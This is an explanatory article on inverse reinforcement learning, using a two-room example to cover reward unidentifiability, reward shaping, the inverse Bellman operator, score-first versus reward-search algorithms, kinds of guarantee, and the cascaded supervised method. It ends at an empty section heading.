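# Algorithms for recovering reward functions from optimal policies in inverse reinforcement learning

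## What inverse reinforcement learning asks

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent can take in each situation, and the agent is assumed to seek as much reward as it can get over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the observed agent the *expert*, as most of the field does. Any agent, including a laboratory rat, can be an expert if its choices are optimal or nearly optimal for the reward in question.

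*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kalman, who posed a version for control systems in 1964 as the inverse problem of optimal control. Since the 1980s, economists have used a closely related approach, dynamic discrete choice, to infer people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) find in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields have developed much the same mathematics. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell stated it formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

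### The forward problem

Both directions need a model of an agent acting in an environment, usually a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ from a finite set $S$ and picks an action $a$ from a finite set $A$. It receives a real-valued reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

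For example, a simple environment might have two states, s0 and s1, such as a cold room and a warm room. The agent can either "stay" in its current state or "move" to the other one. Nothing is random, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The discount factor is 0.5. The reward is 0 in s0 and 1 in s1, whichever action the agent takes. The expert moves in s0 and stays in s1.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In general it gives a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to each action in each state; a deterministic policy, like this expert's, always picks the same action in the same state. The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from each starting state $s$ if it follows the policy for ever:

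$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\text{ actions chosen by }\pi\Big].$$

An agent that stays in s1 forever collects a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The expert starts in s0, collects nothing on the first step, and then collects the same rewards one step later, so the value of s0 under its policy is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

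The optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the best total discounted reward obtainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with a free choice of actions from then on. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

The optimal Q-value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action at the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The highest Q-value in a state is that state's optimal value, $V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$.

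Although the unknown function appears on both sides of the equation, exactly one solution exists, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess. As Rawat and Rust explain, this is because applying the right-hand side to any two guesses shrinks the distance between them by at least the factor $\gamma$. In the two-room environment, starting from 0 for both states gives values of 0 for s0 and 1 for s1 after one pass, then 0.5 and 1.5, then 0.75 and 1.75, approaching 1 and 2. The Q-values can then be computed from the state values.

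| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | move | 0 | s1 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| s0 | stay | 0 | s0 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| s1 | stay | 1 | s1 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| s1 | move | 1 | s0 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

In every state, a greedy policy picks an action with the highest Q-value, and a policy that is greedy with respect to $Q^*$ is optimal. Here, that policy moves in s0 and stays in s1, as the expert does. A single wrong choice in either state lowers the return by 0.5 if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

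Finding an optimal policy for a given reward is the forward problem. It takes a few lines of arithmetic with two states, but much more computation with many. One pass of the substitution takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, by Rawat and Rust's count, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. This matters for the inverse problem too, since a method that tries one reward after another may have to solve the forward problem for each.

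### From behaviour back to reward

Now take the reward away and keep everything else. In the version that Ng and Russell formalised, the observer has the decision process without its reward, together with the expert's policy $\pi_E$. The task is to find a reward function $r$ for which $\pi_E$ is optimal. Writing $Q^*_r$ for the optimal Q-function that $r$ implies, this means that every action the expert takes must have the highest Q-value in its state:

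$$\pi_E(a\mid s)>0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;Q^*_r(s,a)=\max_{a'}Q^*_r(s,a').$$

Ng and Russell also studied a case they considered more realistic, in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories (recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions).

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to imitate an expert without recovering a reward. It copies the policy by fitting a map from states to actions, as one would fit any other prediction rule, and it doesn't assume that the expert is optimal at anything. Ng and Russell had two uses for the reward in mind. A scientist may want it for its own sake, as an account of what a person or an animal is after, and an engineer may want to use it to train a capable agent by reinforcement learning. For the engineer's purpose, they held that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's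 *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes in its account of their paper.

Transfer is the most important of these claims. Arora and Doshi, who credit the point to Russell, observe that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier or less noisy transitions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward remains as good as before. In the two-room example, suppose someone rewires the environment so that "stay" takes the agent to the other room and "move" does nothing. A copy of the expert's policy chooses "move" in s0 and never leaves the cold room. An agent that has the reward and knows about the rewiring solves the forward problem again and reaches the warm room in one step.

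Economists want rewards for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little evidence of what drivers there would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how owners with those preferences would behave under other taxes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in navigation, where researchers used 110 million trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters for the routes that Google Maps users prefer. This improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

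### Why many rewards fit

The problem as stated has a trivial solution, which is to set the reward to 0 everywhere. All Q-values are then 0, so every action ties for best and every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward therefore solves every inverse problem of this kind without explaining the expert's behavior. Any other constant reward does the same, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that, as a result, no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. Conversely, an agent whose reward really is zero may behave in any way, including one that looks purposeful.

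Requiring the expert's action to be strictly better than the alternatives would rule out the zero reward, but many other rewards would remain. In the two-room environment, a reward of 10 in s1 fits as well as a reward of 1, and so does −3 in s0 with 0 in s1. Any reward that depends only on the state fits if it is higher in s1 than in s0. These rewards differ from the original only by a scale factor and an added constant, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats such differences as a matter of representation. For instance, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four states into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

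Rewards that depend on actions bring a less innocent ambiguity. Take any function $h$ of the state, known as a potential, and form a new reward:

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s).$$

This operation, called reward shaping, leaves optimal policies unchanged. The added terms cancel over a whole trajectory, except for $-h(s)$ at the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. For example, setting $h$ to 1 in s0 and 2 in s1 replaces the reward for being in the warm room with a penalty of 0.5 for each action that differs from the expert's. The new reward is −0.5 for staying in s0 or moving in s1, and 0 otherwise.

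In the original environment, no observation of an optimal expert could show whether it was seeking warmth or avoiding fines. The two rewards lead to different behaviour in the rewired environment, where the agent that avoids fines chooses "move" in s0 and stays in the cold, just as the copied policy did. Rawat and Rust note that, in general, rewards that imply the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under another. The argument from transfer therefore holds only if the observer has picked the right reward, or one close enough to it, from among those that fit.

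Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who credit Russell with the observation, point out that the reward remains unidentifiable even under perfect information about optimal behaviour. In the example of the two rooms, the observer knows the expert's entire policy and still learns nothing about warmth and fines. The small number of trajectories that an observer usually has, to which Arora and Doshi attribute the ambiguity, therefore cannot be its only cause, and more data of the same kind would not help. A method must either add a principle for choosing among the rewards that fit, or return the whole set, which Ng and Russell characterised.

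### Scores and soft choices

One part of the problem, predicting what the expert will do, can be treated as multi-class classification, a familiar task in machine learning. A learner receives example inputs with their correct labels, such as photographs with the names of the animals in them, and must label new inputs. Many classifiers use a score function $q(x,y)$, which assigns a number to each pair of input $x$ and label $y$, and predict the label with the highest score. *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data* (2016) describes training a score function to rank each example's correct label above all others. One way to measure failure is to sum, over the examples, the gap between the highest score and the correct label's score. A function that scores everything equally also brings this sum to zero, much as the zero reward makes every policy optimal,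 so practical versions usually require the correct label to score higher than the others by some margin.

The same kind of classifier can predict the expert's choices if states are the inputs and actions are the labels. Choosing the highest-scoring action then resembles following a greedy policy, but *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* cautions that classification does not naturally account for how one decision leads to the next. A classifier for the two rooms might give the expert's action a score of 1 and the other action a score of 0 in each state. It would predict the expert perfectly, but its top score would be the same in both rooms, whereas the optimal Q-values of 1 and 2 show that the warm room is the better place to be. The classifier's scores don't reflect this difference because its training examples only compare actions within the same state.

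So far the expert has never put a foot wrong. Real people in the same situation do different things on different days, and a single inferior choice contradicts the assumption of optimality. Many methods therefore assume a *soft expert*, whose reward at each step includes a bonus of $\sigma$ times the entropy of its policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. In the Bellman equation for its soft Q-values a smooth maximum replaces the ordinary one, and the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft Q-value divided by $\sigma$:

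$$Q_\sigma(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\sigma\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q_\sigma(s',a')/\sigma},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_\sigma(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_\sigma(s,a')/\sigma}}.$$

As $\sigma$ shrinks towards 0 the soft expert becomes greedy, and as $\sigma$ grows it chooses more evenly. In the two-room environment it takes the better action about 62 per cent of the time when $\sigma$ is 1, and over 99 per cent when $\sigma$ is 0.1. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should value randomness for its own sake, but economists derive the same formulas by assuming that the expert always chooses what is best for it while responding to passing influences that the observer cannot see. Under either interpretation, the frequencies give information about the reward that an optimal expert's choices do not. With a zero reward the soft expert would pick each action half the time, so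 62 per cent rules out a zero reward. However, rewards that differ only by reward shaping still produce the same frequencies, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) classes the problem as ill-posed for both optimal and soft experts.

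## Two routes from observed behaviour to a reward

The score function of a classifier that predicts the expert perfectly ranks the expert's action first in every state, as does the optimal Q-function of a reward that explains the expert. Bilal Piot, Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin connected the two in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) by showing that one formula pairs every score function with exactly one reward. Their set-policy framework also separates algorithms that fit a score function first from those that look for a reward directly.

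### Policies as sets of actions

A set-policy gives each state a non-empty set of actions, without probabilities. The expert's set-policy, $E(s)$, contains the actions that the expert takes with positive probability in state $s$. The optimal set-policy of a reward $r$ contains every action that ties for the highest optimal Q-value:

$$A^*_r(s)=\arg\max_{a}Q^*_r(s,a).$$

The probabilities with which an expert chooses between equally good actions can be left out because they don't affect whether its policy is optimal. An expert that tosses a coin between two such actions does as well as one that always picks the same one. Geist (2016) explains this in *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine*, a habilitation thesis that covers the framework.

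The expert is optimal for $r$ exactly when $E(s)\subseteq A^*_r(s)$ in every state. The zero reward passes this test, since its optimal set-policy contains every action. Geist therefore considers two other conditions. *Exact* inverse reinforcement learning requires the two sets to be equal. *Relaxed* inverse reinforcement learning requires $A^*_r(s)\subseteq E(s)$, so that every action that is optimal for the recovered reward is one the expert takes. If the expert is optimal for its true reward $r_E$, the relaxed condition gives a chain:

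$$A^*_r(s)\subseteq E(s)\subseteq A^*_{r_E}(s).$$

An agent that optimises the recovered reward then also acts optimally under the true reward. The zero reward does not satisfy the relaxed condition if the expert avoids some action in at least one state.

For a deterministic expert, the relaxed and exact conditions are the same, because the only non-empty subset of a set with one action is the set itself. They differ when the expert varies its choices. Suppose it sometimes stays in the cold room and sometimes moves, because both are equally good. A relaxed solution may make moving strictly better. The expert is then no longer optimal for the recovered reward, but an agent that learns to optimise this reward still takes only actions that the expert also takes.

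The framework is of little use for a soft expert, which takes every action in every state with positive probability. $E(s)$ contains all actions, so every reward meets the relaxed condition, and only the zero reward and its shaped versions meet the exact one. All the information about a soft expert's reward is in its action probabilities, which set-policies omit.

Two sets now describe the two tasks. One contains the score functions that rank the expert's actions first, and the other contains the rewards whose optimal actions are the expert's:

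$$H_E=\{q:\arg\max_a q(s,a)=E(s)\text{ for all }s\},\qquad C_E=\{r:A^*_r(s)=E(s)\text{ for all }s\}.$$

Checking whether a score function belongs to $H_E$ only requires comparing the actions' scores in each state. In the two-room environment, "move" must have the higher score in s0 and "stay" in s1. Membership of $C_E$ is harder to check because it requires working out the optimal Q-values. Suppose the reward is 3 for any action in the warm room, 1 for staying in the cold room and 0 for leaving it. Moving out of the cold room is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, whereas staying one step longer and then moving is worth 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so this reward is in $C_E$. If staying in the cold room instead earns a reward of 2, an agent can collect 4 by never leaving, which is more than the 3 from moving out, so the reward is not in $C_E$.

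### The inverse Bellman operator

The Bellman optimality equation gives the optimal Q-function in terms of the reward. Moving one term across gives the reward in terms of the optimal Q-function. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, apply the rearranged equation to any score function $q$, which defines the inverse Bellman operator $J$:

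$$(Jq)(s,a)=q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}q(s',a').$$

A classifier's scores are not sums of discounted rewards, so it may seem odd to treat them as Q-values. But they are the optimal Q-values for the reward $Jq$, and for no other reward. The proof uses the Bellman optimality operator, which is the right-hand side of the original equation:

$$(T_r q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}q(s',a').$$

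$Q^*_r$ is the only fixed point of $T_r$, meaning the only function that $T_r$ leaves unchanged. If two functions differ by at most $d$ at every state and action, their maxima in any state also differ by at most $d$. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces it to at most $\gamma d$. Two fixed points at distance $d$ would therefore satisfy $d\le\gamma d$, which is possible only if $d=0$.

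The equations $r=Jq$ and $q=T_rq$ are the same equation with its terms rearranged. Hence $r=Jq$ holds exactly when $q$ is the fixed point of $T_r$, that is, when $q=Q^*_r$. Two things follow:

- Every reward comes from some score function. Given $r$, take $q=Q^*_r$, and then $Jq=r$.
- No reward comes from two different score functions. If $Jq_1=Jq_2=r$, both $q_1$ and $q_2$ are fixed points of $T_r$, so they are equal.

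This makes $J$ a one-to-one correspondence between score functions and rewards, and its inverse takes a reward $r$ to $Q^*_r$. Since $q$ is the optimal Q-function of $Jq$, the highest-scoring actions under $q$ are the optimal actions under $Jq$, so $J$ maps $H_E$ exactly onto $C_E$. If $H_E$ also includes score functions in which other actions tie with the expert's, $J$ maps it onto the whole feasible reward set, which Ng and Russell characterised in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the same proof for continuous functions, with an integral in place of the sum.

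The table shows $J$ applied to two score functions for the two rooms: the optimal Q-values, and the scores of 1 and 0 from a classifier that predicts the expert's actions perfectly.

| State | Action | Optimal Q-value | Reward from it | Classifier's score | Reward from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | move | 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| s0 | stay | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 |
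| s1 | stay | 2 | 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| s1 | move | 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 |

The operator recovers the reward for warmth from the optimal Q-values. From the classifier's scores, it recovers the reward for avoiding fines, apart from a doubling and an added constant. Both rewards are in $C_E$, so both results are correct. The difference comes from the scores. Subtracting a number $h(s)$ from every score in state $s$ preserves the ranking of actions but changes the reward exactly as reward shaping with the potential $h$ does. A classifier's training examples compare actions only within a state, so they don't determine $h$. Which shaped reward the operator returns therefore depends on the values of $h$ that the training procedure happens to produce.

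A similar operator exists for soft experts. *IQ-Learn* (2021) proves that, for any fixed policy, this inverse soft Bellman operator maps soft Q-functions one-to-one onto rewards. A method can therefore search over Q-functions instead of rewards without losing any candidate rewards.

### The two generic algorithms

Applying $J$ takes one pass over the states and actions. Going the other way, from a reward to its optimal Q-function, means solving the forward problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeated substitution may need almost 700 passes to cut the initial error to a thousandth. A score-first method only ever goes in the cheap direction:

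```
SCORE-FIRST
Input:  the expert's states and actions; the discount factor;
        transition probabilities, or a sample of transitions
1. Find a score function q whose highest-scoring actions,
   in every state, are actions the expert takes.
2. Set r = Jq.
Output: r
```

A reward-search method starts from the other end. In its plainest form it goes in the expensive direction once for every reward it tries:

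```
REWARD SEARCH
Input:  the expert's states and actions; the discount factor;
        transition probabilities, or a simulator
1. Choose a reward r.
2. Solve the forward problem to find the optimal Q-function of r.
3. If its highest-valued actions, in every state, are actions
   the expert takes, stop. Otherwise change r and go to step 2.
Output: r
```

Step 1 of the score-first method is ordinary classification. The dynamics enter only in step 2, through the average over next states. Piot, Geist and Pietquin's 2014 paper shows that when the transition probabilities are unknown, a single observed transition from $s$ to $s'$ gives an unbiased estimate of the reward, $q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')$. Suppose "move" worked only half the time in the cold room and had a score of 1, while the best scores were 1 in the cold room and 2 in the other. The estimates would be 0.5 after a failure and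 0 after a success, and their average, 0.25, is the reward that $J$ assigns. The cascaded method, a score-first algorithm, fits a regression to such estimates.

These transitions have to include actions that the expert doesn't take. The expert in the two rooms never stays in the cold room, so an observer with only its trajectories must guess where staying leads. Step 2 cannot compute a reward for staying without that transition.

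Reward search uses the dynamics every time it tests a reward, but it can run the test without solving the full forward problem. The expert is optimal for $r$ if it cannot increase its expected cumulative reward by deviating from its policy once and then following it again. Checking this only requires evaluating one known policy, which is much easier than finding the best one. Klein, Geist and colleagues base a reward-search algorithm on this shortcut in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*.

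### Matching trajectories

Trajectory matching is a form of reward search that tests candidate rewards differently. It solves the forward problem for a candidate reward, runs the resulting policy, and compares its trajectories with the expert's. Geist describes versions that measure the difference between feature expectations and others that measure the divergence between two probability distributions over whole trajectories.

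If the features mark which room the agent is in, the feature expectation is the discounted number of steps spent in each room. The expert starts in s0, spends one step there and then stays in s1, which gives 1 for s0 and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 for s1. An agent trained on a candidate reward that favours the cold room never leaves s0, which gives 2 for s0 and 0 for s1. Because these values differ from the expert's, the algorithm tries another reward.

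This comparison can succeed even when an agent would choose differently from the expert. Suppose the expert always starts in the warm room and the candidate reward is a penalty of 10 for every move. The optimal agent stays in the warm room, as the expert does, so their trajectories match. But the agent would also stay in the cold room if it were there. An observer who knows the expert's whole policy would reject this reward under the set-policy test, because it makes the wrong action optimal in s0.

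| | Score-first | Reward search by optimal Q-values | Trajectory matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | expert's actions; transitions | expert's actions; transition probabilities or a simulator | expert's trajectories; transition probabilities or a simulator |
| What it solves repeatedly | nothing beyond the classifier's own training | the forward problem, or the value of a known policy | the forward problem, then the visits of its solution |
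| Where the dynamics enter | once, when computing the reward | in the test of each reward | in the test of each reward |

Geist objects to trajectory matching because the forward problem is complex and a source of errors, and because a simulator is hard to obtain when the environment includes people, as in a spoken dialogue system. Set-policy algorithms also did better than trajectory matching in the experiments of *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With a score-first method, anyone who wants an agent as well as a reward must still solve the forward problem once at the end.

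### Four kinds of guarantee

Theorems about these methods bound different quantities, and a bound on one may give no information about another. In the table, $r_E$ is the expert's true reward, $\hat r$ is the recovered reward, and $\hat\pi$ is a policy that is optimal for $\hat r$. The average is over starting states drawn from a distribution $\nu$. For the transfer guarantee, $p'$ is the changed dynamics and $\hat\pi'$ is a policy that is optimal for $\hat r$ under those dynamics.

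| Guarantee | Quantity it bounds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-optimality | $\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[V^*_{\hat r}(s)-V^{\pi_E}_{\hat r}(s)]$ | how far the expert is from optimal under the recovered reward |
| Imitation | $\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[V^{\pi_E}_{r_E}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}_{r_E}(s)]$ | how much worse than the expert the agent does under the true reward |
| Reward-recovery | $\lVert\hat r-r_E\rVert$, after normalisation | how far the recovered reward is from the true one |
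| Transfer | $\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[V^*_{r_E,p'}(s)-V^{\hat\pi'}_{r_E,p'}(s)]$ | how much the agent loses under the true reward when the dynamics change |

Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, give the expert-optimality and imitation quantities as alternative targets for inverse reinforcement learning. The expert-optimality gap is zero when all the expert's actions are optimal for the recovered reward. The imitation gap is zero when all the actions that are optimal for the recovered reward are actions of an optimal expert. Only the exact set-policy condition ensures that both gaps are zero.

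An expert-optimality guarantee can mean little by itself. Under the zero reward, the expert's shortfall is exactly 0, but an agent that optimises this reward may, at worst, stay in the cold room and leave the warm one. It then earns 1 less than the expert under the true reward from either starting room. Scaling down a wrong reward causes the same problem less obviously. If the recovered reward is 1 in the cold room and 0 in the warm one, the expert falls short by 1 from either room. Multiplying that reward by 0.001 reduces the shortfall to 0.001, but the agent still goes to the cold room.

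*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) grades rewards by the expert's shortfall, so a reward can be a candidate without fitting perfectly. The zero reward gets a perfect grade. Klein and colleagues concede that their expert-optimality bound holds trivially for the zero reward, but they argue that their algorithm is very unlikely to return it. All actions tie under that reward, and they say a classifier that picks among them at random has the worst possible error rate, which is one half with two actions. This is a good reason to trust the algorithm's output, but it depends on the classification error, not on the bound on the expert's shortfall.

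The next table gives the shortfalls and losses for three rewards in the two rooms. In the rewired version, "stay" and "move" swap their effects. The figures are the same whichever room the agent starts in.

| Recovered reward | Expert's shortfall | Agent's loss, original rooms | Agent's loss, rewired rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0 | up to 1 | up to 1 |
| −0.5 for staying in s0 or moving in s1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
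| 1 in the warm room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An imitation guarantee rules out the zero reward here but not the fines. A method can also meet such a guarantee without recovering a reward. If the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method in *A Multiplicative Weights Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* is guaranteed to learn a policy nearly as good as the expert's, and the policy may be substantially better.

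Reward-recovery guarantees are the strongest of the four. If the recovered reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one at every state and action, any policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the dynamics. An agent that optimises the recovered reward therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value, in the original environment or a changed one.

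But the distance means little without normalisation. The largest difference between the warmth reward and the zero reward is 1, and between the warmth reward and the fines it is 1.5, although only the fines reproduce the expert's behaviour. Suppose the observer also knows that the reward for staying is 0 in the cold room and 1 in the warm room. Exactly one potential shapes the fines to match these values, and it turns them into the warmth reward. But fines of 1 would fit an optimal expert just as well as fines of 0.5, and the same normalisation turns fines of 1 into a reward of 1 for each of the expert's actions and 0 for the others. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli estimate the whole feasible reward set, so they don't have to pick one reward.

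A transfer guarantee needs either information from outside the original environment or an assumption that substitutes for it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, without such information, an observer needs some criterion for choosing which policy to deploy in the new setting.

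## Fitting a score function first and computing the reward from it

Applying the inverse Bellman operator exactly requires the transition probabilities, but an observer often has only recorded transitions. *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) introduced cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning (CSI), which uses a regression to make up for the missing probabilities. Klein's doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (2013, in French), describes the method in detail.

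### Classification, then regression

CSI takes two sets of data. One contains states paired with the expert's actions in them. The other contains transitions $(s,a,s')$ that need not come from the expert, such as those of an agent acting at random. The method runs once through three steps:

1. Train a score-based classifier on the expert's pairs. This gives a score function $q$ and a policy $\pi_C$ that picks the highest-scoring action.
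2. For each transition $(s_i,a_i,s'_i)$, compute a reward sample $\hat r_i=q(s_i,a_i)-\gamma\max_{a'}q(s'_i,a')$.
3. Train a regressor to predict $\hat r_i$ from $(s_i,a_i)$. The function it learns is the recovered reward $\hat r$.

The regression averages the samples when an action can lead to several states, and it estimates rewards for actions that no transition covers. CSI can use any score-based classifier in step 1 and any regressor in step 3.

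In the two-room example, the classifier with scores of 1 and 0 gives the expert's actions a reward of +0.5 and the others −0.5. The expert collects 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1 from either room. Deviating once and then resuming the expert's policy gives a total of −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. Any single deviation therefore lowers the total, which is enough to make the expert's policy optimal.

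Because $q$ is the optimal Q-function of the exact reward $Jq$, an agent that optimises this reward in the original environment learns the classifier's policy, including its mistakes. If the classifier wrongly scores "stay" highest in the cold room, the agent will choose "stay" there too. CSI can therefore outperform its own classifier in the original environment only if the regression differs from the exact reward in a way that helps, for instance by extending a simple pattern in the reward to states that the expert never visited.

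### Actions the expert never takes

The regression can fail if the only transitions are the expert's own. In the two rooms, both of the expert's actions give a reward sample of 0.5. A reward of 0.5 everywhere fits these samples perfectly and makes every policy optimal. Klein points out that a regressor could even give the untried actions higher rewards than the expert's.

Klein makes up the missing samples with a heuristic. For each state in the expert's data and each action the expert did not take there, it adds a sample with the reward $\min_j\hat r_j-1$, which is 1 less than the lowest reward among the samples from the expert's actions. In the two rooms this is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which happens to be the exact value.

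Other scores that predict the expert equally well give a worse result. Suppose the expert's action scores 10 in the cold room and 1 in the warm room, and the other action scores 0 in both. The expert's samples are then 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 9.5 for leaving the cold room and 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for staying in the warm one, and the heuristic gives −0.5 to the other two actions. Under this reward, an agent that starts in the warm room and stays there collects a discounted total of 1. An agent that shuttles between the rooms loses 0.5 each time it returns to the cold room and gains 9.5 each time it leaves, for a discounted total of about 5.7, so the expert is no longer optimal. The exact reward for leaving the warm room is 0 − 0.5 × 10 = −5, which would have cancelled the gain from shuttling. Klein acknowledges that CSI's theorem does not cover the heuristic, and supports its use with experiments.

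### A bound on the expert's shortfall

The theorem applies to CSI with real transitions and is an expert-optimality guarantee. Let $\rho_E$ be the share of time that the expert spends in each state in the long run, and let $\hat\pi$ be an optimal policy for the recovered reward. Then

$$0\le\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\left[V^*_{\hat r}(s)-V^{\pi_E}_{\hat r}(s)\right]\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\epsilon_C\,\Delta q+\epsilon_R\,(1+C_{\hat\pi})\Big).$$

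In the definition of the last term below, $\rho_t(s)$ is the probability that an agent starting from $\rho_E$ and following $\hat\pi$ is in state $s$ after $t$ steps.

| Term | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon_C$ | $\Pr_{s\sim\rho_E}\left[\pi_C(s)\neq\pi_E(s)\right]$ | how often the classifier disagrees with the expert |
| $\Delta q$ | $\max_s\left(\max_a q(s,a)-\min_a q(s,a)\right)$ | the widest spread of scores within one state |
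| $\epsilon_R$ | $\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\lvert(Jq)(s,\pi(s))-\hat r(s,\pi(s))\rvert$ | the average regression error in the expert's states, for the worst choice of actions |
| $C_{\hat\pi}$ | $(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\max_s\rho_t(s)/\rho_E(s)$ | how far the new agent strays into states that the expert seldom visits |

The proof, which Klein credits to Bilal Piot, splits the shortfall into three parts by inserting the exact reward $Jq$:

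$$V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat r}-V^{\pi_E}_{\hat r}=\left(V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat r}-V^{\hat\pi}_{Jq}\right)+\left(V^{\hat\pi}_{Jq}-V^{\pi_E}_{Jq}\right)+\left(V^{\pi_E}_{Jq}-V^{\pi_E}_{\hat r}\right).$$

The last bracket compares the expert's value under two rewards that differ only by the regression error. An expert that starts from $\rho_E$ remains distributed according to $\rho_E$, so each step adds at most $\epsilon_R$ before discounting, and the total is at most $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. The first bracket makes the same comparison for $\hat\pi$, which may visit states that have little weight in $\epsilon_R$, so its bound includes the factor $C_{\hat\pi}$.

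The middle bracket contains the classification error. No policy does better than $\pi_C$ under $Jq$, so the bracket is at most the expert's loss relative to the classifier. The expert loses at most $\Delta q$ each time the two disagree, which happens on a fraction $\epsilon_C$ of steps, so the average loss on the first step is at most $\epsilon_C\Delta q$. The later steps together add at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that bound, so the total is at most $\epsilon_C\Delta q/(1-\gamma)$.

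With a discount factor of 0.99, a score spread $\Delta q$ of 1 and a perfect regression, a classifier that errs on 1 per cent of steps gives a bound of 1, as large as the spread. Klein warns that $\Delta q$ may contain another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, since scores that resemble long-run returns can vary as widely as those returns. The factor $C_{\hat\pi}$ equals 1 if the new agent behaves like the expert, but nobody can compute it until CSI has produced a reward.

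$C_{\hat\pi}$ can also be infinite. The expert in the two rooms eventually stays in the warm room, so $\rho_E$ is zero in the cold room. This makes $C_{\hat\pi}$ infinite for any policy that leaves the warm room, and a classifier could be wrong about the cold room without raising $\epsilon_C$. Klein's corollary for the ideal case therefore assumes that $\rho_E$ is positive in every state. If the classifier and the regressor are also perfect, the expert's policy is the only optimal policy for the recovered reward, which rules out the zero reward.

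### Mountain car and highway

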